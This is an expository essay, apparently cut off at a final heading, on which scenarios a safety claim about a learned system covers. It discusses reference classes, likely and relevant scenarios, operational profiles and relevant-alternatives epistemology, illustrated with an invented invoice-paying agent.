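# Which scenarios a safety claim covers: likely scenarios, relevant scenarios and the time horizon, for learned systems and in the analogy with evolution

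## What a safety claim says, and the reference class problem

A safety claim about a learned system states that the system behaves acceptably across some set of scenarios. A learned system gets its behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward. A scenario is a type of situation the system could face, including its inputs, permissions and surroundings. People who call a system safe often don't say which scenarios they mean. Some are making a likely-scenario claim, which covers the scenarios the system will probably encounter within a certain period, called the time horizon. Others are making a relevant-scenario claim, which covers every scenario that passes some test of relevance, however improbable. A system can satisfy the likely-scenario claim and fail the relevant-scenario claim. A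 likely-scenario claim can also go from true to false when the time horizon grows from a month to ten years.

The choice matters for any machine, but it is harder to ignore with learned systems, because their developers see how the system behaves on examples and have to infer the rest. The training distribution is the mix of situations these examples come from, in which some kinds are common and others rare or absent. Deployment, the use of the system outside training and testing, whether inside the developer's company or by the public, has its own distribution, which may not resemble the training distribution. The same gap appears in an argument from biology, in which evolution "trained" humans in one set of environments and they now live in another. Whether that counts as a failure of training depends on which environments belong in the comparison.

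### The parts of the claim

In an invented example, an agent (a learned system that acts through software and does more than answer questions) pays invoices for 1,000 firms and handles 1,000,000 a month. Most are routine, with a known supplier and an order on file. Some are irregular, with a missing order number or a total that does not add up. A few contain forged instructions that a fraudster has added to make the agent send the money elsewhere. A firm may also one day mistakenly give the agent authority over its whole bank account instead of only letting it pay approved invoices.

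Someone who claims that this agent is safe must specify several things before anyone can check the claim. "This agent" may mean the trained network alone, or the network together with a rule that holds large payments until a person approves them. The harm may be money sent to the wrong party, or it may include late payments and leaked account numbers. The speaker must also name the set of scenarios and the period, and give a figure for exposure, the number of occasions on which a scenario could arise (copies of the system times uses times duration). Finally, the speaker must choose between "all" and "nearly all" scenarios, and "nearly all" requires a way of counting. An agent that copes with two of the four kinds of scenario above copes with half of them if we count by type, but it may get 99.99% right if we count by invoice.

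Suppose that a month's record looks like this, with a wrong payment as the only harm:

| Scenario | Invoices in the month | Wrong payments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 979,900 | 10 | about 1 in 98,000 |
| Irregular | 20,000 | 40 | 1 in 500 |
| Forged instructions | 100 | 30 | 3 in 10 |
| Authority over the whole account | 0 | 0 | no rate |
| All invoices | 1,000,000 | 80 | 1 in 12,500 |

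"The agent is safe" has no definite truth value until someone names the set of cases it covers, much as "it is raining" has none without a place. If the speaker means that wrong payments stayed below 1 in 10,000 over the month's invoices, she is right. If she means that the rate stayed that low among invoices with forged instructions, she is badly wrong. If she means to include the firm that hands over its whole account, the record doesn't show whether she is right. Two engineers in the same room can often tell from context which set is meant, but a safety claim passes from a developer to a customer to an insurer, and each of them may assume a different set without noticing.

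Greater exposure can make an unlikely scenario likely. Suppose each firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of handing over the whole account by mistake, independently of the others. For one firm, the chance over a year is about 0.12%, so its finance director could reasonably leave the scenario out. The company that runs the agent for all 1,000 firms is exposed to 12,000 firm-months a year, and the chance that at least one firm makes the mistake is about 70%.

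### One event under many classes

The rates in the table depend on how the invoices are sorted, and someone else could sort them differently. Suppose an invoice with new bank details arrives from a supplier the firm has paid for ten years. The agent wrongly pays 1 in 50,000 invoices from long-standing suppliers and 1 in 200 invoices with new bank details. It has handled almost no invoices that fit both descriptions, so it is unclear whether the chance of a wrong payment here is 0.002% or 0.5%.

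This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases (here, scenarios) over which someone states a probability. John Venn described the difficulty in the 1860s, and Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives a precise version. The problem arises for a case e and a property F when e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and Pr[F | S₁] ≠ Pr[F | S₂]. If one class contained the other, one could at least prefer the narrower, but that rule doesn't apply to classes that only partly overlap.

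Their illustration comes from the philosophy of law. A rodeo draws 1,000 people, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of those present are former Boy Scouts, and 9 of these paid; three are Canadians, and 2 of these paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. He has a 99% chance of having dodged the fee as an attendee, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian. These figures contain a slip, because nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so Alfred must have been counted twice and must have paid. If eleven or more people paid, the counts no longer show whether he did, and he again has several probabilities, each correct for its class.

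Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, describes problems with this advice. Classes cannot always be ranked by narrowness. For example, males who weigh more than 80 kilograms and males with dark hair are both narrower classes than males, but neither is narrower than the other. Narrowing a class as far as possible also leaves only one member, for which there are no statistics. Wesley Salmon therefore added a requirement of homogeneity, which means dividing a class by every property known to change the probability of the outcome, and by no others. In practice, this requirement conflicts with the need for reliable statistics, because each further division leaves fewer cases to count.

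The choice of reference class has had legal consequences. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Buchholz's main example, a court needed the total weight of heroin that Charles Shonubi had smuggled into New York on eight trips, when only the last load, 427.7 grams, was known. One estimate multiplied that load by eight, which treats Shonubi as his own reference class. The judgment based on it was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". A later estimate used 117 Nigerian smugglers whom officers had caught at the same airport between his first trip and his last. Commentators asked why the class should not be all smugglers at that airport, or all Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, where he worked.

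The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects most theories of probability, not only the frequency theory, in which a probability is a frequency in a class and so varies with the class. Versions of the classical theory (equally possible cases), the logical theory (degrees of support by evidence), the propensity theory (physical tendencies) and the subjectivist theory (degrees of belief) each face their own form of the problem. Other versions, which Hájek called "no-theory" theories, avoid it but leave something else unexplained. For example, a subjectivist who asks only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another has no reference class to choose, but also has no explanation of why those degrees of belief should guide anyone's actions.

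He then separated two problems. The metaphysical one concerns what there is to know. If an event falls under many classes and none of them is privileged, the event seems to have no single probability. Hájek answered that probability relates an event to a condition, as distance relates two places. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probability and define conditional probability as a ratio of unconditional ones, but Hájek took conditional probability as basic. On this view, the chance of a wrong payment given a long-standing supplier and the chance given new bank details are two compatible facts, and there is no missing third fact about the chance of a wrong payment under no condition at all.

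The epistemological problem is how to choose which conditional probability to act on. Someone at the firm has to decide whether to let the payment go through, and she may know both probabilities exactly and still not know which to use. Hájek conceded that his answer to the metaphysical problem does not help her. Redescribing the numbers as her own degrees of belief does not help either. Jonathan Fuller proposed a version of this for medicine, in which a patient's risk is the doctor's credence. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that the real difficulty remains, since the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations count.

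A more recent account presses the dependence further. According to Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, every probability is the output of a prediction method: somebody picks out certain features of a situation and discards the rest, and a rule then turns what is left into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate. Other doctors might have described her differently. Höltgen does not conclude that such numbers are useless. They earn their keep over sets of events, when they are calibrated, which means that the predictions for a set add up to the number of events that occur in it:

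p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d,

where each y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Calibration says how many events to expect without saying which. For that reason it supports good decisions only over events that matter equally, and Höltgen's result on expected utility assumes calibration separately on each group of events with the same stakes.

That condition matters for the invoice agent. A rate of 80 wrong payments per million is a sound basis for a budget if all wrong payments cost about the same. If forgers ask for a hundred times the usual sum, the budget can be far too small even when the pooled rate is exactly right. The company then needs a separate rate for forged instructions, and it has 100 cases a month from which to estimate it.

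### What statistics can do over many predictions

So far the difficulty has concerned single cases, such as the invoice or Alfred, but learned systems make millions of predictions. Suppose a hospital trains two models to predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. The models are equally accurate overall but flag different patients, and the hospital sends nurses to the patients its chosen model flags. Machine learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Roth and Tolbert call it the reference class problem at scale, and argue that scale makes the problem smaller, though one would expect the arbitrariness to grow with the number of predictions.

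A model is ε-consistent with a reference class when its average prediction over the class is within ε of the rate at which the event occurs there. Suppose two models are ε-consistent with every class that anyone has thought to check, but their predictions differ by more than ε on a substantial share of cases. Those cases form two groups, one where the first model gives the lower number and one where it gives the higher, so at least one group is large. That group is also a reference class, one that nobody had thought to check. The two models' averages over it differ by more than ε, so the true rate cannot be within ε/2 of both. Whatever the data turn out to be, at least one model is therefore wrong there by a measurable amount, more than ε/2.

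Suppose two models estimate the chance that an invoice is fraudulent. On 50,000 of a million invoices, the first model's estimates average 2% and the second's average 12%. The company investigates a sample of this class and finds fraud in 11%, so the first model's estimates there are 9 points too low on average. Raising them all by 9 points lowers its squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, also called the Brier score) by the class's share of all invoices times the square of the gap, here 0.05 × 0.09², or about 0.0004. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the company can make such corrections only a limited number of times. The procedure stops when no large disagreement remains. Each correction also makes a model more accurate, so nobody has a reason to keep the old version.

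Roth and Tolbert had published the procedure with Scott Weinstein in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). Roth and Tolbert give an example in which two models each have a squared error of at most 0.1 and must agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Leaving out constant factors, this takes 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the theorem that includes the constants. With the same settings, the maximum is 25,600 rounds, which is still little work for a computer. Behzad and colleagues also ran the first empirical test. They took five datasets common in fairness research, including records on reoffending and credit, and built pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions. The procedure converged quickly and left the models with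 almost identical predictions.

This result removes one common worry, that a company could be stuck with two equally well supported models that recommend different treatment for a large part of the population. Roth and Tolbert are clear that it does not extend to individual cases. Two models can come to agree about Alfred because each has the right average for some group that includes him, but that average may still be a poor guide to his case.

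A further limit, that the result covers only "95% of cases", matters more for a safety claim. The remaining 5% of the agent's monthly load is 50,000 invoices, and all 100 with forged instructions could be among them. If ε shrinks to 1 in 10,000, the share of invoices that carry forged instructions, the formula that gave 34,000 data points gives about 95 trillion, or some eight million years of invoices. That figure is too pessimistic, because it is an upper bound and because shrinking ε tightens both how far the models may differ and how often, which the original procedure sets separately. The method still learns about a class by sampling it, so it needs more data for rarer classes, which are often the ones people ask about in safety work. It makes no correction for a class that never appears in the sample.

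### Whether deep networks escape the problem

Buchholz makes the bolder argument that deep neural networks can, in some settings, find a suitable reference class by themselves. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units, and training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next.

Buchholz treats the choice of a class as the choice of a statistical model, where the features the model uses are the properties that define the class. In classical statistics, a model with few features defines a broad class and ignores things that matter, while a model with very many defines a narrow class and overfits, memorising accidents of its examples and predicting new cases badly. Deep networks often behave differently. Even when each image has more pixels than the dataset has images, a large network can fit every training example perfectly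 and still do well on new ones. Buchholz connects this with the training method, stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error and tends to settle on simple solutions with small weights. He reasons that the network uses all the relevant features because training minimises the error, and only those features because the solution is simple. The resulting class is narrow and homogeneous, and it is supported by plenty of data.

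Roth and Tolbert reject this in a footnote because equally accurate networks often disagree about individual cases, which they consider strong evidence against him. If training found the right class for an individual, retraining should find it again. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) traces some of this disagreement to data collection. Another sample from the same population would have produced an equally good model with a different probability for the same person, but someone who collects data only once never sees this. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) measures disagreement within a Rashomon set, which is a set of models that perform about equally well. One of its measures is the share of test cases on which two models' predictions differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs.

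The objection is strong where outcomes are uncertain, but weaker for image classification, Buchholz's favourite example. He also claims to find a well-justified class, not a provably correct one. High accuracy leaves little room for multiplicity, because at least one of two classifiers is wrong wherever they disagree, so two that each err on 1% of images can disagree on at most 2%. But the reference class problem hardly arises in these cases, since the picture itself leaves little doubt about whether it shows a cat. Buchholz borrows a harder case from Salmon, that of William Smith, a 40-year-old heavy smoker. Nothing in a file settles whether Smith will be alive in fifteen years, so equally accurate models can differ considerably in cases like his.

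The argument that a network uses all relevant features also has a gap. It assumes that a network that left one out could reduce its error further by using it, which is true only while some error remains. The networks in question fit their examples exactly, and when features outnumber examples, many different sets of features can produce an exact fit. Suppose that every forged invoice in the agent's training data carried an outdated letterhead. A network that uses only the letterhead has found a narrow but wrong class, yet it makes no mistakes on those examples. Using the changed account number as well would therefore not reduce its error, and a preference for simple solutions may well favour the letterhead.

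Buchholz grants that his conclusion fails when training stops short of the lowest possible error, and when a network gives way to slight changes in its input, as several designs do. He also makes the usual assumption that training cases and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, good results on test cases are a reason to expect good results later. The assumption is reasonable for next month's routine invoices, but it doesn't help with the firm that hands over its whole account, because the record contains no such firm. Somebody has to decide which known cases that scenario resembles, perhaps other mistakes with permissions, or perhaps trials in which the developer staged the error. These may well give different answers, and a record of a million paid invoices doesn't help anyone choose between them.

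## Claims about the scenarios a system is likely to meet

The company that runs the invoice agent may choose to claim only that the agent is safe in the scenarios it is likely to meet, and promise nothing about a firm that hands over its whole bank account. "Likely to meet" has three readings, and an agent can be safe under one but not another.

### Three readings of "likely"

On the actual reading, the claim covers the scenarios that the agent will in fact meet within the period. If no firm gives the agent control of its account this year, the claim doesn't cover that scenario, so even an agent that would empty any account it controlled counts as safe. Nobody can list the scenarios in advance, so the speaker is making a prediction, and she may be right only by luck.

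Engineers usually want a set of scenarios they can write down beforehand. The threshold reading gives them one, because it covers every scenario whose chance of arising within the period exceeds a stated figure, such as 1%. At that threshold, the set excludes the mistake with the account for a single firm, where the chance is about 0.12% a year, but includes it for the company, where the chance is about 70%. How long the period should be is a separate question.

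The weighted reading includes every scenario in proportion to its probability. One multiplies the agent's failure rate in each scenario by that scenario's share of use and adds up the results. The claim is that the total is acceptably low.

If the single firm's agent would certainly misuse the account but never fails otherwise, it is safe on the threshold reading, since 0.12% is below 1%. On the weighted reading, it has a 0.12% chance of causing a disaster in the year, which the finance director can compare with the firm's other risks. On the actual reading, nobody knows yet whether it is safe, and the chance that the claim will prove false is again 0.12%. The weighted and actual readings are connected more generally. If the agent fails independently on a fraction λ of occasions, the chance that n occasions pass without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, which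 everyone may find acceptable, the agent has only a 37% chance of handling a million invoices without a failure.

### Scenarios that are rare one by one

The threshold reading needs a list of scenarios, and somebody has to decide where one scenario ends and the next begins. Imagine 10,000 types of odd request, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the agent this year, independently of the others. None comes near a threshold of 1%. The chance that at least one arises is

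1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

An agent that fails in all 10,000 types and nowhere else is "safe in every likely scenario", and it will probably fail this year.

The 63% figure assumes that the types arise independently. If exactly one of the types is certain to arise, the chance of a failure is 100%, even though each type still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising. If the types only ever arise together, the chance of a failure is 0.01%. Someone who knows only that each type is rare therefore knows very little about the chance of a failure.

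If all the odd requests are counted as one scenario, that scenario has a 63% chance of arising, so it goes on the list. The agent fails it, and the claim is false, even though neither the agent nor its surroundings have changed. Dividing a scenario has the opposite effect. Forged invoices are almost certain to arrive in any given month, but a forged invoice from a particular supplier, for a particular sum, on a particular Tuesday is unlikely. A company that keeps dividing its scenarios can push the probability of each failure below the threshold. This is a form of the reference class problem, and here the person who chooses the classes may also gain from the choice.

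One remedy is to divide the scenarios into types before anyone knows where the agent fails. That prevents cheating, but 10,000 honestly chosen types can still have a combined chance of 63%. Another is to lower the threshold as the list grows. The chance of meeting at least one omitted scenario cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so a company that omits 10,000 types and wants to keep the total below 1% can omit only types with a chance below one in a million. It also has to know how many types it has omitted, including any nobody has thought of. A third remedy is to apply the threshold to all failures together, by claiming that the chance of meeting any scenario in which the agent fails is below 1%. This claim doesn't depend on how the scenarios are divided, but to support it the company must estimate the combined chance of all the failures, which is most of the work that the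 weighted reading requires.

The weighted total does not depend on the division either. If a class with share w and failure rate f splits into two parts, then w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ = wf. Only the estimates become less precise, because each part's failure rate is based on fewer cases.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers adopted the weighted reading long before deep learning. In 1993 John Musa, a specialist in software reliability, described the operational profile, which lists all the operations a system performs and the probability of each. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on StickyMinds, defines an operation as a major logical task that returns control to the system when complete. Musa (1999) gave the example of a telephone product, for which an answered voice call without a pager had a probability of 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17 and a fax call 0.15. Testers can then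 choose test cases in the same proportions, so that the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use. The profile also has to cover rare uses. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) treats it as a basic statistical principle that anyone studying a population must first characterise it, including "the infrequent and exceptional".

An image classifier has no such list of tasks, because it has to label whatever the camera delivers. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapted the operational profile to this case. They want λ, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next random input. To find it, they divide the possible inputs into m cells and compute

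λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m,

where Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate there. The same formula works for the invoice agent with only three cells. The figures below are again invented, and rounder than those in the month's record:

| Scenario | Failure rate | Share of invoices | Share × rate | Share after a rise in fraud | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
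| Routine | 0.00001 | 90% | 0.000009 | 85.1% | 0.0000085 |
| Irregular | 0.001 | 9.9% | 0.000099 | 9.9% | 0.000099 |
| Forged instructions | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 5% | 0.01 |
| All invoices | | 100% | about 0.0003 | 100% | about 0.01 |

At first the agent makes about 3 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices. Forged invoices are 0.1% of the total but cause about 65% of the wrong payments. When forged invoices rise to 5% of the total, the rate of wrong payments becomes about 33 times as high, although the agent is no worse at handling any kind of invoice.

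The table has no row for a firm that hands over its whole account. With 1,000 firms, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this in a given month, the company should expect 1.2 cases a year. If each case lasts a month and affects 1,000 invoices, these cases involve 1 in every 10,000 invoices. Even if the agent failed on a tenth of those invoices, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.00001. But if each of these failures cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary wrong payment, this scenario would account for about 97% of the expected loss.

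Dong and colleagues demonstrated how to get the required shares and rates on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points in a square into two classes that could stand for red and green traffic lights.

The cells must be small enough for every point in a cell to have the same correct label. The researchers found that the closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they chose cells 0.004 wide. The square has sides of length 1, so it contains 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells. They estimated each cell's share of use by kernel density estimation, which replaces every recorded point with a small smooth hump and adds the humps together. To estimate the failure rate in a cell, they drew random points from it and counted how many the classifier got wrong. If recorded points in one cell had conflicting labels, they cautiously counted the classifier as always wrong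 there. Finally, they multiplied each cell's share of use by its failure rate, added up the results, and used the uncertainty in the separate estimates to calculate the uncertainty in the total.

The weighted failure rate was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% when every cell counted equally. It was higher because the classifier's mistakes lay near the border between the two classes, where inputs were also most common. Dong and colleagues give a 97.5% confidence upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound fits their formula only if the figure they list as the variance is really the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.9%.

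Photographs would need too many cells for anyone to visit them all, so the researchers used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They then estimated the shares among the compressed images and tested a random sample of small regions around the originals. They tried this on standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, and a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs.

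### When the mix of scenarios changes

A profile describes past use or a guess about future use, and the rise in fraud shows how much the failure rate can depend on it. Moving one percentage point of invoices from routine to forged adds about 0.002 to the failure rate, more than six times the original rate, while moving one from routine to irregular adds only about 0.00001. The company therefore most needs an accurate figure for the share of forged invoices, which is also the share most likely to change. Fraudsters who discover that the agent pays one forged invoice in five will send more of them, so the profile depends partly on the agent's weaknesses.

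The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning usually reaches a low overall error rate by trading performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. When rare cases become common, errors increase. Medical imaging systems often have this problem when they are trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital that mainly treats military veterans or people from rural areas.

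Dong and colleagues accept that training data often doesn't match later use. Developers deliberately collect similar numbers of examples from each category, partly because they don't yet know how the system will be used. Dong and colleagues reply that engineers can build a separate dataset to represent use, by reweighting existing data or adding simulated cases and records from similar products. This takes less work than it sounds, because estimating the shares of different cases requires no hand-labelled examples. Engineers can also keep estimating the profile of use while the system runs and add a detector for sudden changes.

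This works well against slow drift, but less well against a surge. At a million invoices a month and a failure rate of 0.01, the agent makes over 300 wrong payments a day, about as many as it used to make in a month, and a detector that takes a day to notice the surge lets all of them through. Detection may also take much longer, since the forgeries that fool the agent may look routine to the detector too. It is safer for the company to publish the separate failure rates alongside the total, so that a customer who expects more fraud can recalculate the total with her own shares.

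### Rare cells and thin evidence

Separate rates are only as reliable as the evidence in each cell, and in the method of Dong and colleagues many cells contain no recorded data. They expect most of these cells to stay empty forever, because few small cells correspond to any image that could physically occur. They take the correct label for an empty cell to be the one the classifier gives most often at random points inside it. They assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

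The assumption matters most where the classifier is worst. If the classifier mislabels everything in an empty cell in the same way, the vote counts the wrong label as correct and the estimated failure rate for that cell is zero. Dong and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong if such regions exist, and suggest finding them by other means or paying people to label more points. Their own results give some reason to worry, because the classifier's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. They attribute the low average over cells to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But if the test points are a fair sample of use, as the method assumes for its data, the test error and the weighted estimate measure the same thing. Mistaken labels in empty cells could explain part of the gap, and so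 could chance if the test set was small.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a method that shows where evidence is thin. It divides a system's operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and estimates a component's chance of success separately for each. If the component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, the estimate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), as if it had started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A second number, 2/(r + s + 2), measures uncertainty and shrinks as cases accumulate. The method then weights the situations by how often each occurs and tracks the uncertainty about those weights.

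They applied this to a network that detects objects in images from driving, and asked what share of the people in the images it found:

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

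The network found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the pooled figure does not show. Depending on the starting assumption, the estimated success rate for that situation ranges from about 0.22 to 0.28, while the estimate for clear days hardly changes. The network missed the only truck in the foggy night cases. Simple counting would give a success rate of zero there, but the method estimates 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. An engineer who sees these numbers can keep the vehicle off the road in fog or collect more foggy images first, though collecting enough may take a long time.

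When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, they got the same overall figure of 0.653 but about 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled estimate had. The 95% interval is roughly ±0.03 instead of ±0.006. They call the pooled estimate potentially overconfident, which seems right if the vehicle will drive in a different mix of weather. But if the images are a fair sample of future driving, the narrower interval is about right for the overall rate, apart from complications such as several people appearing in one image. The separate figures for each situation are more useful than the overall figure because they still help when the mix changes.

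The method has limits, several of which Herd and colleagues describe. Each condition multiplies the number of situations by its number of options, so twenty yes-or-no conditions produce over a million situations, most with no data. Old evidence never loses weight, so the estimates can become overconfident if the network's performance changes. The method counts every missed pedestrian equally, whether close to the car or far away. A condition that nobody has met or thought of has no corresponding situation, so it adds nothing to the total.

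### Human categories and the network's own

Engineers who build automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work, including roads, weather and time of day. They describe these conditions in categories that people find natural, such as fog and darkness. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a network's own domain is fundamentally different, because the network receives arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may not be the ones that are hard for a given network. One widely used detector, for example, labelled street art on a building as a bus. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, after its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her. Ryan and McDermid conclude that engineers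 who rely too much on the human description will miss hazards and gain false confidence.

The results from the driving images partly support them. The network found a slightly smaller share of people in clear daylight than it did overall, although clear daylight ought to be the easy case. It must therefore have done better in some of the supposedly harder situations. Weather and time of day evidently capture only part of what makes a person easy or hard for this network to detect. The result for fog does match human expectations, but it rests on only 22 cases.

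A bad division of the cases causes errors when somebody applies the old failure rates to new conditions. Under the original conditions, the weighted total is the same however the cases are divided. Suppose that half the forged invoices carry an outdated letterhead, and that the agent wrongly pays 1% of these and 39% of the others. The average is the 20% in the table. If fraudsters then stop using the old letterhead, forged invoices remain 0.1% of the total and the profile looks unchanged, but the overall failure rate rises from about 0.0003 to 0.0005. The company did not know that the letterhead mattered, so it had no reason to give it a separate row.

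Ryan and McDermid propose to examine the trained network, work out the conditions in which it performs well, and compare these with the human description. Where they find a gap, engineers would first look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and would retrain the network only if the risk were severe and they had no better remedy. Retraining may shift the network's domain and so force them to repeat the safety analysis. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Dong and colleagues avoid human categories in a different way, by basing their cells on distances between inputs. But the classifier may still respond quite differently to two inputs that are close together by that measure, so the method has to test the inside of each cell.

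The National Academies' 2025 report keeps human categories but uses them more strictly. Engineers would list scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set a separate accuracy target for each, requiring the lowest error rates where mistakes would do the most harm. They would then collect enough training data to meet every target, so that successes in a common scenario could no longer offset failures in a rare one. Several teams could draft the requirements independently, and close agreement among their drafts would suggest that the requirements are sound.

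A vehicle on an open road will meet new kinds of object even within its intended conditions, so no catalogue can list everything it will meet. The National Academies' report therefore calls for each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input resembles nothing in training. Engineers can test such a detector only on novelties they already know about, and they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones to come. The report nevertheless calls for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. That requirement covers rare scenarios as well as common ones, so a component that fails in a rare scenario violates it, however unlikely the scenario was thought to be.

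## Claims about relevant scenarios

A requirement of that kind does not depend on how probable a scenario is, so engineers who impose it need another way to decide which scenarios count. They usually say that the system must behave acceptably in every relevant scenario. Until they give a rule for deciding which scenarios are relevant, it is unclear which ones the claim covers.

### Candidate tests

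The simplest test of whether a scenario is relevant is whether it falls within the system's design scope. For an automated vehicle, this scope is the operational design domain. For the invoice agent, it might be a sentence in the contract saying that the agent pays approved invoices from suppliers on the firm's list. A firm that gives the agent control of its whole account is using it outside that scope, so the claim doesn't cover what happens next.

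On a closeness test, the claim covers every scenario that could easily happen, meaning that little about the actual situation would have to change. Suppose a firm's administrator sets the agent's permissions in a menu where "approved invoices" and "all transactions" are next to each other. One wrong selection would give the agent control of the account, so the claim covers that scenario. If the bank also requires two signatures and a phone call, the claim probably doesn't cover it.

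A normalcy test covers every scenario that would need no special explanation if it arose. It covers an invoice without an order number, because people forget order numbers. It doesn't cover a firm handing over its account, because somebody must have misread the menu or clicked in a hurry, so a slip like this can be abnormal even when it is close.

The other three tests are severity (a failure would do great harm), reach (an adversary with stated skills and resources could bring the scenario about) and physical possibility. Applied to the agent, the six give these answers:

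| Test | Routine | Irregular | Forged instructions | Authority over the whole account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design scope | yes | yes | depends on the wording | no |
| Closeness | yes | yes | yes | yes, if one slip is enough |
| Normalcy | yes | yes | yes, for someone who knows that 100 arrive a month | no |
| Severity | no, if sums are small | no, if sums are small | yes, if sums are large | yes |
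| Reach of an adversary | only for a dishonest supplier | only for a dishonest supplier | yes | yes, if she can trick the firm's staff |
| Physical possibility | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If every physically possible scenario counts as relevant, a claim covers all four scenarios and many others, such as a memory fault that turns one supplier's account number into another's. Nobody can test an agent in all of them, so a claim this wide needs a proof or a hard limit, such as an account that never holds more than a week's payments. Some definitions of full alignment are about as wide, since they concern how a system would behave with unlimited power. Counting every severe scenario as relevant has a similar drawback, because it would include a forged court order and a military coup. In practice people combine severity with another condition.

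### Which possibilities one may ignore

Philosophers met the same difficulty in the theory of knowledge. In 1970 Fred Dretske described a zoo visitor who sees a striped animal in a pen marked for zebras. She seems to know that it is a zebra, but from where she stands she can't rule out that it is a mule the zoo has painted. If knowledge required ruling out every possible error, she would know almost nothing. Dretske answered that she has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, such as an antelope, and that in an ordinary zoo the painted mule isn't one of them.

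Dretske accepted the odd consequence that a zoo visitor can know that an animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a painted mule, even though a zebra cannot be a painted mule. Safety claims can leave a similar gap. A finance director may rely on a claim that an agent pays suppliers correctly. Paying the supplier means that no forger has the money, but if the claim's relevant scenarios exclude forged invoices, it gives her no assurance about forgers.

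Dretske still needed to explain what makes an alternative relevant. If the newspapers report that the zoo's zebras died last week, the visitor can no longer ignore the painted mule. David Lewis proposed rules for this in 1996. On his account, a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those she may properly ignore. She may not ignore a possibility that is actually the case, or one to which she gives, or ought to give, enough credence. How much credence is enough depends on the stakes, and when an error would be disastrous, even a little is enough. She also may not ignore a possibility that strikingly resembles another she may not ignore, or one to which she is already paying attention. She may usually assume that her senses and informants are reliable and that her samples are representative. She may also ignore what the people around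 her commonly ignore.

Several of these rules apply well to safety claims. Under the rule about stakes, severity counts as well as probability, so the company would need a better reason to leave out the handover of an account than to leave out a late payment. The rule about resemblance prevents anyone from dismissing forged invoices by dividing them into types until each type looks negligible. The types resemble one another, so anyone who has to consider one of them has to consider the rest.

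Other rules work poorly for safety claims. If attention made a scenario relevant, an auditor could add one to the list by mentioning it, and the company could keep the list short by not inviting the auditor. Lewis accepted something like this for knowledge, which on his view vanishes when philosophers begin to discuss far-fetched doubts. A safety claim should not change with the conversation, though it seems right to require a written reason for dropping a known hazard. A rule that permits ignoring what others ignore would let a whole industry neglect a hazard because every company in it does. The assumption that samples are representative fails when the mix of invoices changes.

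### Two equally improbable bombs

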